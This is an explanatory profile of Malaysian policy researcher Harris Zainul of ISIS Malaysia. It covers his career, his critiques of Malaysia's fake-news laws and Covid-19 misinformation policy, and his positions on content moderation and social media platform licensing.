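# Harris Zainul: career and work on technology and information policy at ISIS Malaysia

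## Who is Harris Zainul, and how did he become Director of Research at ISIS Malaysia?

Harris Zainul is a Malaysian policy researcher and Director of Research at the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur. He studies false information online and the regulation of the large technology companies whose platforms carry it. He also co-founded the Centre for Responsible Technology (CERT), a research centre that ISIS Malaysia launched in January 2026 with support from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates communications and online platforms.

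Zainul now leads research strategy and planning for the whole institute, according to his ISIS Malaysia staff profile, *Harris Zainul*. He is responsible for keeping its work in line with Malaysia's strategic interests and credible to the people who use it. Other people run the individual research programmes, including the one that covers technology, Zainul's own specialism. The conference programme for the Centre for Responsible Technology's *Responsible Technology Conference* of June 2026 lists Farlina Said as "Director" for cyber and technology policy and Calvin Cheng as "Director" for economics and trade.

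The Government of Malaysia and the scholar Noordin Sopiee founded ISIS Malaysia in 1983, according to On Think Tanks' directory entry *Institute of Strategic & International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia*. It is a non-profit and had 58 staff in 2025, compared with an average of 16 for Malaysian think tanks. Its researchers publish on foreign policy, economics, social policy, technology and climate. They also take part in "track-two" diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts from different countries) and work for the government on request. ISIS Malaysia prepared the Knowledge-Economy Master Plan of 2002 under a steering committee that the finance minister chaired, and it helped a royal commission on the police write its 2005 report. The institute tries to turn research into policy through PRAXIS, its main annual conference. By its own account, staff first hold closed-door roundtables with officials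 and other interested parties, then run public panels, then write policy briefs for decision-makers.

The state helped to found ISIS Malaysia and the prime minister chooses its chairman, though the institute calls itself autonomous. Anwar Ibrahim appointed Mohd Faiz Abdullah chairman for three years from 17 February 2023, according to The Star's *Mohd Faiz Abdullah is new Isis Malaysia chairman* (2023). Abdullah still led the institute in August 2026, by then as executive chairman.

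### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning to deceive anyone, while disinformation is false information that someone creates or spreads in order to deceive. If a man makes up a herbal cure for Covid-19 to sell, and a worried aunt forwards his message to the family chat because she believes it, he is spreading disinformation and she is spreading misinformation, even though the message is the same. Telling them apart requires knowing the sender's intent, which is hard to establish for an anonymous text that has been forwarded many times.

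In *The COVID-19 Infodemic in Malaysia*, Zainul and Said (2020) use slightly different definitions. They define misinformation as the unintentional creation of false information and disinformation as its intentional creation, so their definitions cover only the person who made the claim, not the people who pass it on. As a general term they prefer the neutral "false information". Malaysian officials were still saying "fake news" at the time, which Zainul and Said thought too vague and politically charged to be useful. Much of what Zainul has since argued about Malaysian law concerns whether the authorities should treat the aunt like the man selling herbs.

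### Education and public roles

Zainul has a Bachelor of Laws with honours from the University of Liverpool and a master's degree in International Studies and Diplomacy from SOAS, the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. ISIS Malaysia doesn't give his graduation years, but he had finished both degrees by August 2020, when he and Said listed their degrees in the Covid-19 paper.

He also holds three undated certificates in subjects close to his research: one from Reuters in digital journalism, one from the University of Reading in how international law applies to cyber operations, and one from the World Health Organization (WHO) in managing infodemics. The WHO uses "infodemic" to mean too much information, both accurate and false, which makes it hard for people to find reliable guidance. He came to technology policy through law and diplomacy, and none of his listed qualifications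 is in computing or engineering.

Before his current post he held several public roles, mostly in schemes for young people. ISIS Malaysia lists them without dates.

Zainul worked in the office of the Deputy Prime Minister as a Special Officer and a Perdana Fellow. A special officer is an aide on a minister's staff. A Perdana Fellow is more junior and takes part in a mentoring and internship scheme that the Ministry of Youth and Sports introduced in 2013. The scheme attaches two fellows to each minister, according to the Borneo Post. ISIS Malaysia does not name the deputy prime minister Zainul worked for, and several people have held that office since 2013, at times two at once. It is also unclear whether he was a fellow and a special officer at the same time or one after the other.

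He was also an elected member of the Malaysian Youth Parliament, where young people debate motions and learn how Parliament makes laws but have no power to legislate. The youth ministry ran it until the Cabinet decided in October 2023 to hand it over to Parliament itself, and 526 people took part between 2015 and 2024, according to the body's own site, Parlimen Belia Malaysia. At least the first election was contested. In a written reply to the Dewan Rakyat (2014), the lower house, the youth ministry reported that 120 of 433 candidates had won seats in a ten-day online vote in October 2014. Later sessions began in 2017 and 2019, and ISIS Malaysia does not specify which session Zainul sat in.

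Two of his other roles were ministerial appointments. The National Youth Consultative Council is a long-running forum through which the youth ministry hears from young people. Its 35th term was in 2025–26, when the ministry was trying to draw members from a wider range of backgrounds, according to The Sun.

It is less clear when Zainul joined the Youth Task Force on Foreign Policy. Malay Mail (2019) reported that on 14 February 2019 the foreign minister, Saifuddin Abdullah, announced a platform for youth organisations to comment on Malaysia's international relations. A month later, more than 30 people from such organisations met in Kuala Lumpur to set up a group with a very similar name, according to Majlis Belia Malaysia's *Youth Taskforce On Foreign Affair & Diplomacy* (2019). They planned to send their conclusions directly to the foreign, youth and education ministers. This could be the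 task force listed on Zainul's profile, but the names do not quite match. The youth groups also formed theirs themselves, on the foreign minister's instructions, whereas a minister appointed Zainul to his. Without a membership list, his appointment cannot be dated to 2019.

### From analyst to director

Zainul was writing for ISIS Malaysia by July 2017. The oldest item on his staff page, a commentary on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations called *A Common Regional Identity*, dates from that month. The institute does not give his start date, so he may have joined earlier.

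The best evidence for his job titles is what editors and conference organisers published at the time. Several early mentions come from the first two years of the pandemic, when he was commenting on Covid-19 rumours: a contributor page at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank (*Harris Zainul*); a BFM 89.9 radio interview, *How Do We Cure An Infodemic?* (2020); and a news report, *Government needs planned Covid-19 infodemic response* (Vethasalam, 2021). Later ones include a South China Morning Post article by Azmi (2023) and the PRAXIS programme that ISIS Malaysia issued in August 2024.

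| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Analyst | Zainul and Said; Lowy Institute |
| 19 October 2020 | Analyst | BFM 89.9 |
| 2 May 2021 | Analyst | Vethasalam |
| 8 December 2022 | Senior analyst (*Penganalisis Kanan*) | Astro Awani interview on the ISIS Malaysia profile |
| 5 July 2023 | Deputy director of research | Azmi |
| 13 August 2024 | Deputy Director (Research) | ISIS Malaysia |
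| 15 June 2026 | Director of Research | Centre for Responsible Technology |

These dates show when someone used each title, and each promotion came some time earlier. He became a senior analyst between May 2021 and December 2022, and deputy director between December 2022 and July 2023. The date of his promotion to director is the least certain, because almost two years separate the final use of "deputy" from the first dated use of "director". Newspapers still called him "an analyst" in 2024 and 2025, but journalists use that word for nearly anyone at a think tank, so it isn't evidence of which post he held.

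Zainul rose from analyst to Director of Research in under six years. ISIS Malaysia has not explained his promotions. His first Covid-19 studies came out before any of them and may have contributed, but at least part of his rise looks like the institute promoting its own staff, because colleagues moved up over the same period. Said was also an analyst in 2020 and is now a director, and Cheng went from fellow in August 2024 to director by June 2026.

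His promotion from deputy to director may also have changed his title more than his work. In August 2024, when he was still deputy, the institute's short biography already described him as directing its research "to advance Malaysia's strategic interests", and the June 2026 biography uses the same phrase. The description of his field did change. In 2024 it was policy responses to mis- and disinformation and the governance of social media platforms. By 2026 it was "the governance of large technology companies and online safety", and the summary no longer mentioned false information.

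### The Centre for Responsible Technology

Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil launched CERT at a hotel in Kuala Lumpur on 15 January 2026, with MCMC chairman Salim Fateh Din attending. According to Free Malaysia Today's *New research body launched to boost tech governance*, Abdullah argued in his speech that markets alone do not account for long-term harm to society or protect vulnerable people, and that regulation often comes after the damage is done. CERT would work in the gap between markets and regulation and supply policymakers with evidence. Abdullah (2026) had made a longer version of this argument six days earlier in *The imperative for responsible technology*, writing that societies cannot govern technology on the basis of anecdotes, and that researchers should examine what a technology can do together with its social effects and the harm it does to the environment.

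The Centre for Responsible Technology's *About us* page lists four research areas. "Society" covers how platform design, algorithms and business models affect work, communities and civic life. "Sustainability" covers the environmental footprint of technology, especially the data centres that AI requires. "Safety" covers disinformation, financial scams and algorithmic bias, and "security" covers rivalry between states over chips, supply chains and software standards. Zainul's work falls mostly under safety, with some overlap with society.

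He is one of three researchers on CERT's founding team, along with Said and Cheng. Abdullah leads both CERT and ISIS Malaysia. The centre has its own mandate, but its founders were already colleagues at the institute.

On 15 June 2026 CERT held a one-day conference on childhood in the digital age, and Zainul moderated the first session, on making online spaces safer for children. Much of the hour was about the Online Safety Act 2025 (ONSA), which places safety duties on platforms and had been in force for almost six months. The organisers' questions were about whether the Act had made children any safer, how the plan to keep under-16s off social media fitted in, and online gaming, which the Act does not cover. The panellists were a ministerial adviser who had helped to draft the legislation, Unicef Malaysia's chief of child protection, and Eneng Faridah Iskandar Sastrawidjaja, deputy managing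 director of MCMC, the regulator that had helped to set up Zainul's centre.

### Ties to the regulator and to the platforms

The Centre for Responsible Technology (CERT) is open about MCMC's involvement. Its introduction describes it as a collaboration between ISIS Malaysia and MCMC and as an "autonomous research centre", and its conference programme credits MCMC with "foundational support". Neither document states the amount or duration of this support, or whether MCMC has any say over what the centre studies. "Support" could mean a grant, staff, premises or some mixture. MCMC is also not independent of the government of the day, and Azmi described it in 2023 as the communications ministry's enforcement arm.

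Zainul has also consulted with Google, TikTok and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, according to the *Our people* page of the Centre for Responsible Technology (CERT). The page gives these partners as examples, which suggests there are others, and it includes no dates, fees or subjects. It also doesn't make clear whether a company paid him, paid ISIS Malaysia or shared the cost of a project. ISIS Malaysia's own profile of Zainul mentions only that he has consulted for "the public and private sectors". Of his two fellow researchers, Cheng has consulted for Google and Said has carried out projects for Microsoft.

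None of this is unusual for a think tank, and some of it is useful. Someone who has worked with a platform may know how it decides what to take down, which is very hard for outsiders to learn, and a centre backed by MCMC can get MCMC's deputy head to speak at an event. The danger is mostly that researchers will avoid certain subjects. A researcher whose centre depends on the regulator may put off a paper on whether the regulator oversteps, and one who hopes for more work from TikTok may criticise other companies instead. The regulator and the platform have opposing interests, but a researcher can still go easy on both. Whatever Zainul does, critics can also dismiss CERT's endorsement of an MCMC policy as bought, even if CERT endorsed the policy on its merits.

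Zainul has made this argument himself about other institutions. In their 2020 paper, he and Said praised Sebenarnya.my, the fact-checking portal that MCMC oversees, but warned that because it is close to the authorities, it could lose public trust if trust in the government fell. They wanted more support for fact-checkers outside government. In *Building a more robust and resilient information ecosystem*, Zainul (2022) urged Malaysians to pay for news so that newsrooms could rely less on outside funders, particularly those with political connections, "which could affect real and perceived independence". Neither paper was about research centres, but MCMC also backs CERT, so the same reasoning seems to apply there.

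His published record is somewhat reassuring, because he has been willing to disagree with both the government and the industry. In July 2023, after MCMC had threatened Meta with legal action over posts about race, religion and royalty, he welcomed the company's agreement to cooperate. But he told Azmi that the category was "quite broad" and that the government should specify what it considered undesirable, to limit abuse and ease fears of censorship. In 2024 he urged caution over the government's plan to license social media platforms and, a few months later, co-wrote a rebuttal of an industry group that opposed it. All of this predates CERT, however, so it doesn't show how he writes about MCMC now that MCMC supports his centre.

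Disclosure is the weaker point. CERT prints a disclaimer under Abdullah's article separating the author's views from those of CERT, ISIS Malaysia and MCMC. This protects the institutions from blame for a writer's views but does not identify the writer's clients. At PRAXIS in August 2024, Zainul moderated a panel on regulating platforms while protecting free speech, and one of the four people on stage was Anuar Fariz Fadzil, then TikTok Malaysia's head of public policy. Zainul's biography in the programme mentions no consultancies. He may not yet have done any work with TikTok, but CERT does not date that work, so neither the audience then nor readers now could tell. His profile could list the year, client and subject of each job on one line.

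## How did his research come to centre on false information?

Zainul first wrote about diplomacy and trade. His ISIS Malaysia page lists eight items from 2017 and 2018, none of them about false information. They deal with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), climate change as a problem for the region's diplomacy, foreign investment and the Korean peninsula, including the June 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. He kept some of these interests, writing about dams on the Mekong in November 2019 and, a year later, about what South Korea could do for the countries along the river.

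By then most of his writing was about Malaysian politics, and he came to false information through a political fight over a law.

### The Anti-Fake News Act

The Barisan Nasional government introduced the Anti-Fake News Act in 2018. It punished people who created, published or passed on news that was "wholly or partly false", a definition quoted in Stratsea's *Info-demic in Malaysia* (2020). The maximum penalty was a fine of RM500,000 (about US$122,000 at the time), six years in prison, or both. In May 2018, Barisan Nasional lost the election to Pakatan Harapan, a coalition that had promised to repeal the Act. But Barisan Nasional still dominated the upper house and could delay repeal for up to a year.

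Zainul wanted the Act repealed, but he thought that repeal alone would not solve the problem. In ISIS Malaysia's *No silver bullet for fake news in a new Malaysia* (2019), which first appeared in The Diplomat, he argued that its definition of fake news was so broad that people could not tell what was illegal. The Act also put nearly all the liability on users and gave social media companies no direct duty to take anything down. He doubted that the heavy penalties would deter anyone, because criminologists have found that how likely offenders are to be caught matters more than how severe the sentence is, and anonymous posters are hard to catch.

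He also rejected the idea that true claims will beat false ones without state intervention. He argued that people readily believe whatever fits their ethnic, religious or social identity. He pointed to two narrower models. France's law against manipulating information applied only during official election periods. Germany required social networks to let users report illegal content and to remove such content by a deadline, with fines of up to €50 million. Zainul acknowledged that both models had critics.

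Parliament repealed the Act in October 2019, according to *Malaysia*, an analysis by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19. Khoo (2021), in *The fake news ordinance is more draconian than we think*, dates the repeal to 2020. One may be the date of the vote and the other the date the repeal took effect.

Three weeks after the Diplomat article, Zainul published "Tech threat to democracy". People on social media had been posting photos of themselves taken ten years apart, and he suggested that the same comparison for social media and democracy would give mixed results. In January 2020 he wrote about cybertroopers, people whom political groups pay or organise to post on their behalf. He argued that propaganda was old, but that social media, data analytics and finely targeted advertising had greatly increased its scale and precision. Haciyakupoglu had already described political groups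 using cyber troops and bots in the 2018 campaign in *The 'Fake News' Label and Politicisation of Malaysia's Elections* (2018).

### Covid-19 and the criminal law

Malaysia reported its first Covid-19 case on 25 January 2020. A week later, Sukumaran (2020) quoted Zainul in a South China Morning Post article about rumours about "infected" mandarin oranges and home remedies. The health minister was already calling misinformation a "more critical" issue than the disease.

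Zainul published his first policy brief on the subject on 2 April. ISIS Malaysia still listed him under economics, trade and regional integration, so false information was not yet his official specialism. The brief dealt with two laws that the authorities were using against people who spread Covid-19 rumours:

| Law | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 505(b), Penal Code | "Statements conducive to public mischief" | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
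| Section 233, Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | "Improper use of network facilities" | One year in prison, a RM50,000 fine, or both |

By 23 March the authorities had opened 43 investigations and charged six people under Section 505(b). Several lawyers defended that section as better than Section 233, because it applies only to statements that affect "public tranquility", whereas Section 233 can cover a message sent to annoy. Zainul (2020), in *Malaysia’s Infodemic and Policy Response*, accepted this but pointed out that Section 505(b) does not require the statement to be false, so a journalist who broke a true and alarming story could in theory be guilty.

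He presented this as a hypothetical, but the journalist Wan Noor Hayati Wan Alias soon faced six years in prison over Facebook posts about Covid-19. She had criticised the government for letting a cruise ship with Chinese tourists dock in Penang. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, reported the case in *Malaysian journalist faces six years in prison over COVID-19 Facebook posts* (2020).

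Zainul criticised the existing criminal laws but proposed a new one, which would apply only to Covid-19 disinformation. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person acted intentionally and that the falsehood had caused harm or was reasonably likely to. A man selling herbal cures could therefore be guilty, but an aunt who innocently forwarded his message would not be. The law would name the kinds of falsehood it covered, such as unproven remedies and messages that impersonate the authorities, so that people would know what was illegal. Sentences would depend on the harm, the reach of the message, the context and whether the sender belonged to a coordinated group or used a position of authority.

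He conceded that a determined liar could hide behind fake accounts or operate from abroad, where Malaysia would struggle to get help from other governments. The law could therefore deter only a fairly small group of people who mean harm and are easy to find.

### False claims about the Rohingya

Zainul's clearest example of the harm that false information could do came from the lockdown, and concerned refugees rather than the virus. Many Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, have sought refuge in Malaysia. From April 2020, social media users spread claims that a Rohingya man was demanding full citizenship for the refugees, that the Rohingya were clashing with police and that the UN refugee agency was paying them an allowance.

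In a July article that ISIS Malaysia republished from East Asia Forum, Zainul wrote that the hostility came from ordinary users, but also from accounts with false identities and anonymous blogs. He took this as a sign that someone was deliberately stirring it up, though he did not say who. He feared that Malaysians were becoming numb to how their government treated refugees. In April the government had turned away a boat carrying 200 Rohingya, and in May it began detaining migrants and refugees. Facebook posts had contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and he thought Malaysia should take that as a warning.

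He wrote that xenophobia existed before the rumours and that political leaders had made it respectable by describing undocumented migrants as carriers of disease. His article therefore does not show how much of the hostility came from false claims, but it makes a good case that fact-checking alone would not end it. Malaysia had barely tried fact-checking claims about the Rohingya. The portal Sebenarnya.my published six fact-checks on them in 2020, while it had published about 400 debunks on Covid-19 by June that year.

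The outrage had eased by July 2020. In February 2026 the New Straits Times quoted Zainul in an article on hate speech and false claims around live streams of Parliament. Experts said these could harm vulnerable communities. The wider problem had therefore continued, but ISIS Malaysia's listing of the article does not name the Rohingya, so it is not evidence that the campaign against them had continued too.

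### Counting the rumours

Nobody could count the false claims circulating in Malaysia because so many spread through encrypted chats, so Zainul counted the claims that Sebenarnya.my had checked. For their August 2020 study, Zainul and Said took the 377 entries on the portal's coronavirus page from January to 15 June and removed general warnings and eight clarifications that did not refer to a specific claim, leaving 353 fact-checks. Zainul coded each by hand, recording where the claim had circulated, what it was about, whether it impersonated anyone and the apparent reason for making it up.

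Some fact-checks covered more than one claim, which brought the total to 363 claims. Of these, 132 were about something the authorities had supposedly done or decided, and 122 were about infections in a particular place. (Later, the paper gives the number of claims about the authorities as 261, which contradicts its chart and percentages.) WhatsApp and Facebook made up 73% of the places where the claims had appeared. In 86 cases, the message was falsely attributed to an authority, usually the government.

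Sebenarnya.my relies on ministries to confirm or deny each claim, so it mostly checks claims that a ministry can answer. This probably inflates the share of claims about official action in these figures. Zainul and Said warned that their sample was not representative.

Zainul sorted the fact-checks by motive and put 91% of them into a single category that combined trolling with honest belief, because he could not tell the two apart from the text. Stratsea later cited this as evidence that most of the claims were meant to "troll or provoke", and left out the honest believers. Ryan Chua, a researcher who had not worked on the study, recoded a random 15% of the sample and agreed with Zainul on motive 96.3% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each put 91% of claims in the same category at random would agree about 83% of the time. Chua and Zainul agreed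 70.4% of the time on the subject of the claims, where there were more categories to choose from.

The result is also a problem for Zainul's proposed law, which depends on the sender's intent. Unlike a researcher reading screenshots, police can question the sender, but they then have to investigate honest people to learn that they are honest. Zainul and Said themselves argued that even the risk of an investigation can make people afraid to speak.

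Zainul and Said nevertheless repeated the call for a narrow law, dropping impersonation from the list of offences and adding unscientific claims against vaccination. Most of their other recommendations aimed to supply better information. They suspected that rumours had spread because people lacked reliable news. The government had announced the first lockdown with two days' notice and then kept changing the rules, with penalties for breaking them. They proposed a single, constantly updated information centre, fact-checks in all of Malaysia's major languages, and grants for independent fact-checkers. They also wanted an independent media council and a state broadcaster that served the public instead of the state.

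### The Penang supermarket arrest

On 9 August 2020 police in Penang detained a 33-year-old trader over a Facebook post. She had written, wrongly, that a Covid-19 patient had shopped at a local supermarket and that it had closed for sanitisation. Malay Mail's *Covid-19* (2020) gives the police account. She said she had got the story from a WhatsApp group and shared it unchecked to warn her friends. She deleted the post when she learned the truth, but by then it had gone viral and the supermarket's manager had complained to the police. They investigated her under Section 233 and under Section 500 of the Penal Code, which covers defamation.

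Zainul opened his article for the Lowy Institute that month, *Malaysia’s Covid infodemic crime all too easy*, with her arrest. He argued that neither Section 233 nor Section 505(b) distinguishes an honest mistake from a deliberate lie, so someone who only wants to warn friends can be convicted. The government told people not to share what they were unsure of, but it had done little to teach them how to check, for example by comparing sources or searching for earlier uses of a photo. He thought it unfair to punish people for lacking skills that nobody had taught them.

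He did not discuss the supermarket, which had a real grievance because a false report of infection can drive away customers whatever the sender meant. A prompt correction might have addressed much of that grievance without an arrest, though corrections don't always reach the people who saw the rumour.

The government argued that false news caused needless panic and that enforcement was working. MCMC gave panic as its reason for investigating five people in March, according to the technology news site SoyaCincau (2020). On 11 June Ismail Sabri Yaakob, the minister in charge of the non-health side of the response, announced that the police and MCMC had opened no new cases for two weeks, and credited greater public awareness. By 12 July the authorities had opened 266 investigations, and 17 people had been found guilty.

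Zainul and Said's figures partly fit the minister's account. Fact-checks peaked in March and then fell, and the two researchers acknowledged that prosecutions might have deterred some people. But many of the rumours had been about lockdown rules and may have faded as the rules became familiar, and the figures do not show how much each explanation accounts for the fall.

### Vaccines and the emergency ordinance

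The August study did not cover vaccines because Sebenarnya.my had not checked any claims about their development or availability. In *Countering COVID-19 anti-vaccination propaganda*, published in November 2020 just after the first trial results came out, Zainul (2020) urged the government to prepare before false claims took hold. He used a rough division of the public by Kasisomayajula Viswanath, a Harvard professor of health communication, into a large group who accept vaccines, a small group who firmly oppose them, and people in between who have doubts. Because threats could make doubters more opposed, Zainul recommended information and fact-checks for them. He supported prosecution only as a last resort, against committed opponents who created harmful falsehoods.

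His most original proposal was for "truth ambassadors", ordinary people trained to find fact-checks and share them in private chat groups, which official messages rarely reach. He also recommended "inoculation", which means showing people a weakened example of a false claim and explaining the trick before they encounter a real one.

The government took a harsher approach. An emergency ordinance that came into force on 12 March 2021, without public consultation, made it a crime to create, publish or spread "fake news" about Covid-19 or the state of emergency. It also covered anyone who failed to remove such material when the government asked, according to Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia revoke fake news ordinance* (2021). The penalty was a fine of up to RM100,000, three years in prison, or both. The definition again included anything "wholly or partly false", according to the law firm Rahmat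 Lim's *Emergency ordinance on fake news in force from 12 March 2021* (2021).

Communications minister Saifuddin Abdullah defended the ordinance to reporters, saying it applied only to Covid-19 and the emergency, and asked the public to "give us a chance to implement this" (SoyaCincau, *Saifuddin*, 2021).

Zainul had spent a year asking for a criminal law specific to Covid-19. The ordinance was limited to that subject but was otherwise broad. Zainul and Chua (2021) objected that it covered people who spread false news by accident, if the news caused fear or alarm. They pointed out that a warning about a nearby infection is alarming by nature, which is why people pass it on. Higher penalties can't deter someone who doesn't know the message is false, especially while scientists are still debating the facts. They also expected the ordinance to push sceptics into closed groups where no one would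 contradict them, and to convince some that the government had "something to hide".

Two months later, Zainul and Chua (2021) published an alternative, *A framework towards addressing vaccine-related false information in Malaysia*. It began with a Health Ministry poll of 212,006 people in December 2020, in which 67% were willing to have the vaccine, 17% were unsure and 16% refused. Of those who refused, 96.1% were worried about side effects, and Zainul and Chua regarded such doubts as understandable with a new vaccine. They wanted officials to answer questions in real time on social media, staff registration booths in busy places, and go door to door where few people had signed up.

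Fact-checking had lagged behind false claims about vaccines. A search for "vaksin" on the fact-checking portal Sebenarnya.my returned six results, only two of them about vaccine safety. Only 20.4% of internet users had heard of the portal, and 40.6% of those had visited it, or about 8% of all users. Zainul and Chua had more hope for countering false claims before people encountered them. They cited an experiment by the psychologists Jolley and Douglas in which people decided whether to vaccinate an imaginary child. Arguments against conspiracy theories made people more willing to vaccinate if they came before the theories, but not if they came afterwards.

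They also proposed that journalists, fact-checkers, academics and civil society groups act as "trusted flaggers", reporting false vaccine claims directly to MCMC, which would ask the platforms to remove them. They assumed that platforms would respond to MCMC faster than to ordinary users. Independent experts were supposed to make removals look less political, but every request would still go through the regulator.

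They supported prosecution only if the falsehood was likely to cause harm and its creator had "actual or reasonable knowledge" that it was false or misleading. This looks looser than Zainul's 2020 test of intent, since "reasonable knowledge" could cover someone who didn't know but should have. They suggested a warning notice for cases that didn't meet both conditions.

The brief also announced a study of vaccine discussions on Malaysian social media. *Vaccine narratives on social media in Malaysia*, an undated report by Zainul, Said and colleagues, appears to be the result. They set out to learn what people were saying about vaccines and how often anti-vaccine content appeared, which the Sebenarnya.my data could not show. Even so, Zainul wrote in April 2022 that no one truly knew the extent of Covid-19 misinformation online.

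The following month ISIS Malaysia published his chapter on false information and media literacy, written in Malay for a university-backed teaching module. He wrote it with Tashny Sukumaran, the journalist who had quoted him on Covid-19 rumours in February 2020. The module was a chance to teach some digital literacy, the lack of which he had called "arguably at the root of the problem" in the Lowy article.

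## What rules does he want for social media platforms?

Zainul had argued since 2019 that Malaysian law punished ordinary users and required too little of social media companies. From 2023 he wrote mostly about those companies and the officials who ask them to take posts down.

### Openness about removals

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, limits or labels. Zainul wrote about it in *Transparent Content Moderation the Key to Responsible Political Discourse*, published by Fulcrum in June 2023, shortly before elections in six Malaysian states. He explained that software does most of the checking, while users, governments and human moderators do some of the rest. He thought the system had failed at the general election of November 2022, when videos called for a repeat of 13 May 1969, when there were racial riots between Malays and Chinese. A moderator or program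 without knowledge of Malaysian history would miss the reference.

Platforms did not disclose how many moderators they assigned to Malaysia or how well those moderators knew its languages and slang. Zainul wanted them to publish how much false and harmful material they carried, and why they had acted on some posts and left others up. He also suggested that they prioritize posts flagged by trusted local groups during campaigns. In 2021 he and Chua had wanted such reports to go through MCMC, but this version left the regulator out.

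He did not object to every government request. That same month, after Malaysia threatened Meta with legal action, he told Ayamany and Morden (2023) that the company should be more sensitive to local culture when a request concerned "legitimately sensitive topics".

In February 2024, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching denied critics' allegations that the government was getting unfavourable posts taken down. She said that MCMC passed complaints on to the platforms, which decided for themselves, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt doesn’t instruct social media providers to remove content, says Teo* (2024).

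In ISIS Malaysia's *Ensuring transparency in govt’s social media removal requests*, an article for Malaysiakini on 14 March 2024, Zainul first explained how platforms handle government requests to remove posts. The platform checks the post against its own rules and, if the post breaks them, removes it everywhere. Otherwise, it considers whether the post breaks Malaysian law, in which case it may block the post in Malaysia only. It can also refuse the request, for example because it thinks the post is in the public interest.

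In the first half of 2023, the Malaysian authorities reported 847 items to TikTok. The company removed 373 for breaking its own rules and blocked 410 under local law, together 92.4% of the total. Over the same period, Meta restricted about 3,100 items in Malaysia, six times as many as in the previous half-year, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta, TikTok report jump in Malaysia govt requests to remove content* (2023). Meta did not publish how many requests it had received.

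Zainul saw the removal rate as a partial indication of how compliant a platform is. But 92.4% could mean that the requests were sound or that TikTok preferred not to contest them. The 410 blocked items matter most here because TikTok's own rules allowed them, and it blocked them for Malaysian users only because of how it read Malaysian law. Outsiders can't judge whether that reading was fair without seeing the posts.

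MCMC's own figures had a similar gap. It said it had requested the removal of 25,642 items in 2023, of which 15.6%, or about 4,000, were "fake news". Zainul did not object to requests about pornography, scams or gambling, but he argued that some false information is harmless and should stay up. As in 2020, he objected to the term "fake news", and he asked the government to use more specific categories. He also said platforms should send the requests they receive to the Lumen Database, a public archive of takedown requests, and publish more detailed reports, under legal compulsion if necessary.

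### How platform licensing works

By then the government was planning to license the platforms. Social media and messaging services had been exempt from Malaysia's communications licences since 2000, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces Licensing for Social Media and Internet Messaging Services*. On 27 July 2024 MCMC announced that it would end the exemption for the largest services. The regulations followed on 1 August, according to AmCham Malaysia's *New Licensing Requirement for Social Media and Internet Messaging Services* (2024), and enforcement began on 1 January 2025.

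The requirement applies to any social media or messaging service with at least eight million registered users in Malaysia. SoyaCincau listed Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, X and YouTube as covered services. Each had to apply for an annual licence with conditions on data protection, child safety and advertising, according to Astro Awani's interview with Zainul (2024). His ISIS Malaysia page dates the interview to August 2023, almost a year before the announcement it discusses. Running an unlicensed service could bring a fine of RM500,000, five years in prison, or both, and a further RM1,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction.

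Lim (2025) reported in *Malaysia wants Big Tech to get licensed as Asia Pacific cracks down* that X and Google, which owns YouTube, had not applied for licences when the rule took effect. So MCMC stopped waiting for applications, and since 1 January 2026 it has used Section 46A of the Communications and Multimedia Act to treat every service over the threshold as licensed (SoyaCincau, 2025). Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil told Bernama that some platforms were "very proactive" while others ignored complaints, according to Newswav's *Malaysia to enforce full compliance of social media platforms with local laws*.

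### From caution to conditional support

Zainul wrote three articles about licensing in 2024, and his position changed between the first and the second.

The New Straits Times ran the first piece on 1 May, and ISIS Malaysia republished it as *Caution needed in approaching social media licensing* (2024). He understood the appeal of licensing, because the platforms operate from abroad and MCMC could not compel them to remove even child sexual abuse material. But a company that needs the government to renew its licence has a reason to agree to whatever the government asks. Malaysia's printing presses already worked under such a system. The breadth of Section 233 made the danger worse, because the government could cite it in a request without showing that the post was harmful.

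He therefore wanted the government to first publish its removal requests and the platforms' responses, so that the public could judge whether Malaysia needed licensing at all. He welcomed the plan's other apparent aim of making platforms share revenue with the news media.

The campaign group ARTICLE 19 was more hostile. Its *Social Media Licensing in Malaysia* (2024) called the plan a "misguided attempt to increase control over online speech". The group also cited a clause in the Communications and Multimedia Act under which nothing in the Act permits internet censorship.

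Zainul wrote the second article, *Bumpy road to good intentions?* (2024), with Samantha Khoo, then an intern at ISIS Malaysia. The Star published it on 18 July, nine days before MCMC's announcement, and it is mostly about scams. Police put Malaysia's losses to online scams in 2023 at more than RM1.2 billion. Scammers had used deepfakes of the stock exchange's chief executive and a former badminton world number one. Longer sentences do little against anonymous scammers abroad, and most platforms already had rules against scams, so Zainul and Khoo wanted pressure on platforms to enforce those rules. They thought licensing could provide it, given "robust safeguards" for free speech. They did not say what the safeguards should be, and they no longer asked the government to publish its removal requests first.

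The third article replied to the Asia Internet Coalition, an industry group that had written to the prime minister asking him to pause the plan. The New Straits Times published it in August as *Social media platforms cannot hide behind "narrative of neutrality"* (2024), and ISIS Malaysia posted it on 2 September. According to Zainul and Khoo (2024), the coalition argued in its letter that licensing would burden its members and harm innovation, and that self-regulation would be more flexible and responsive. It also described platforms as "neutral conduits for information".

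Zainul and Khoo answered that a platform is not neutral if its algorithm promotes some posts over others to keep people scrolling. They said self-regulation had left plenty of scams, child abuse material and hate speech online, and many platforms had been slow to act on medical falsehoods during Covid-19. The coalition had praised Malaysia's Content Forum, which oversees self-regulation, yet none of the platforms it represented had signed up to the Forum's code. Zainul and Khoo asked how many moderators worked on Malaysia and how well they knew its languages. They compared transparency reports, in which companies choose what to disclose, to students marking their own exams.

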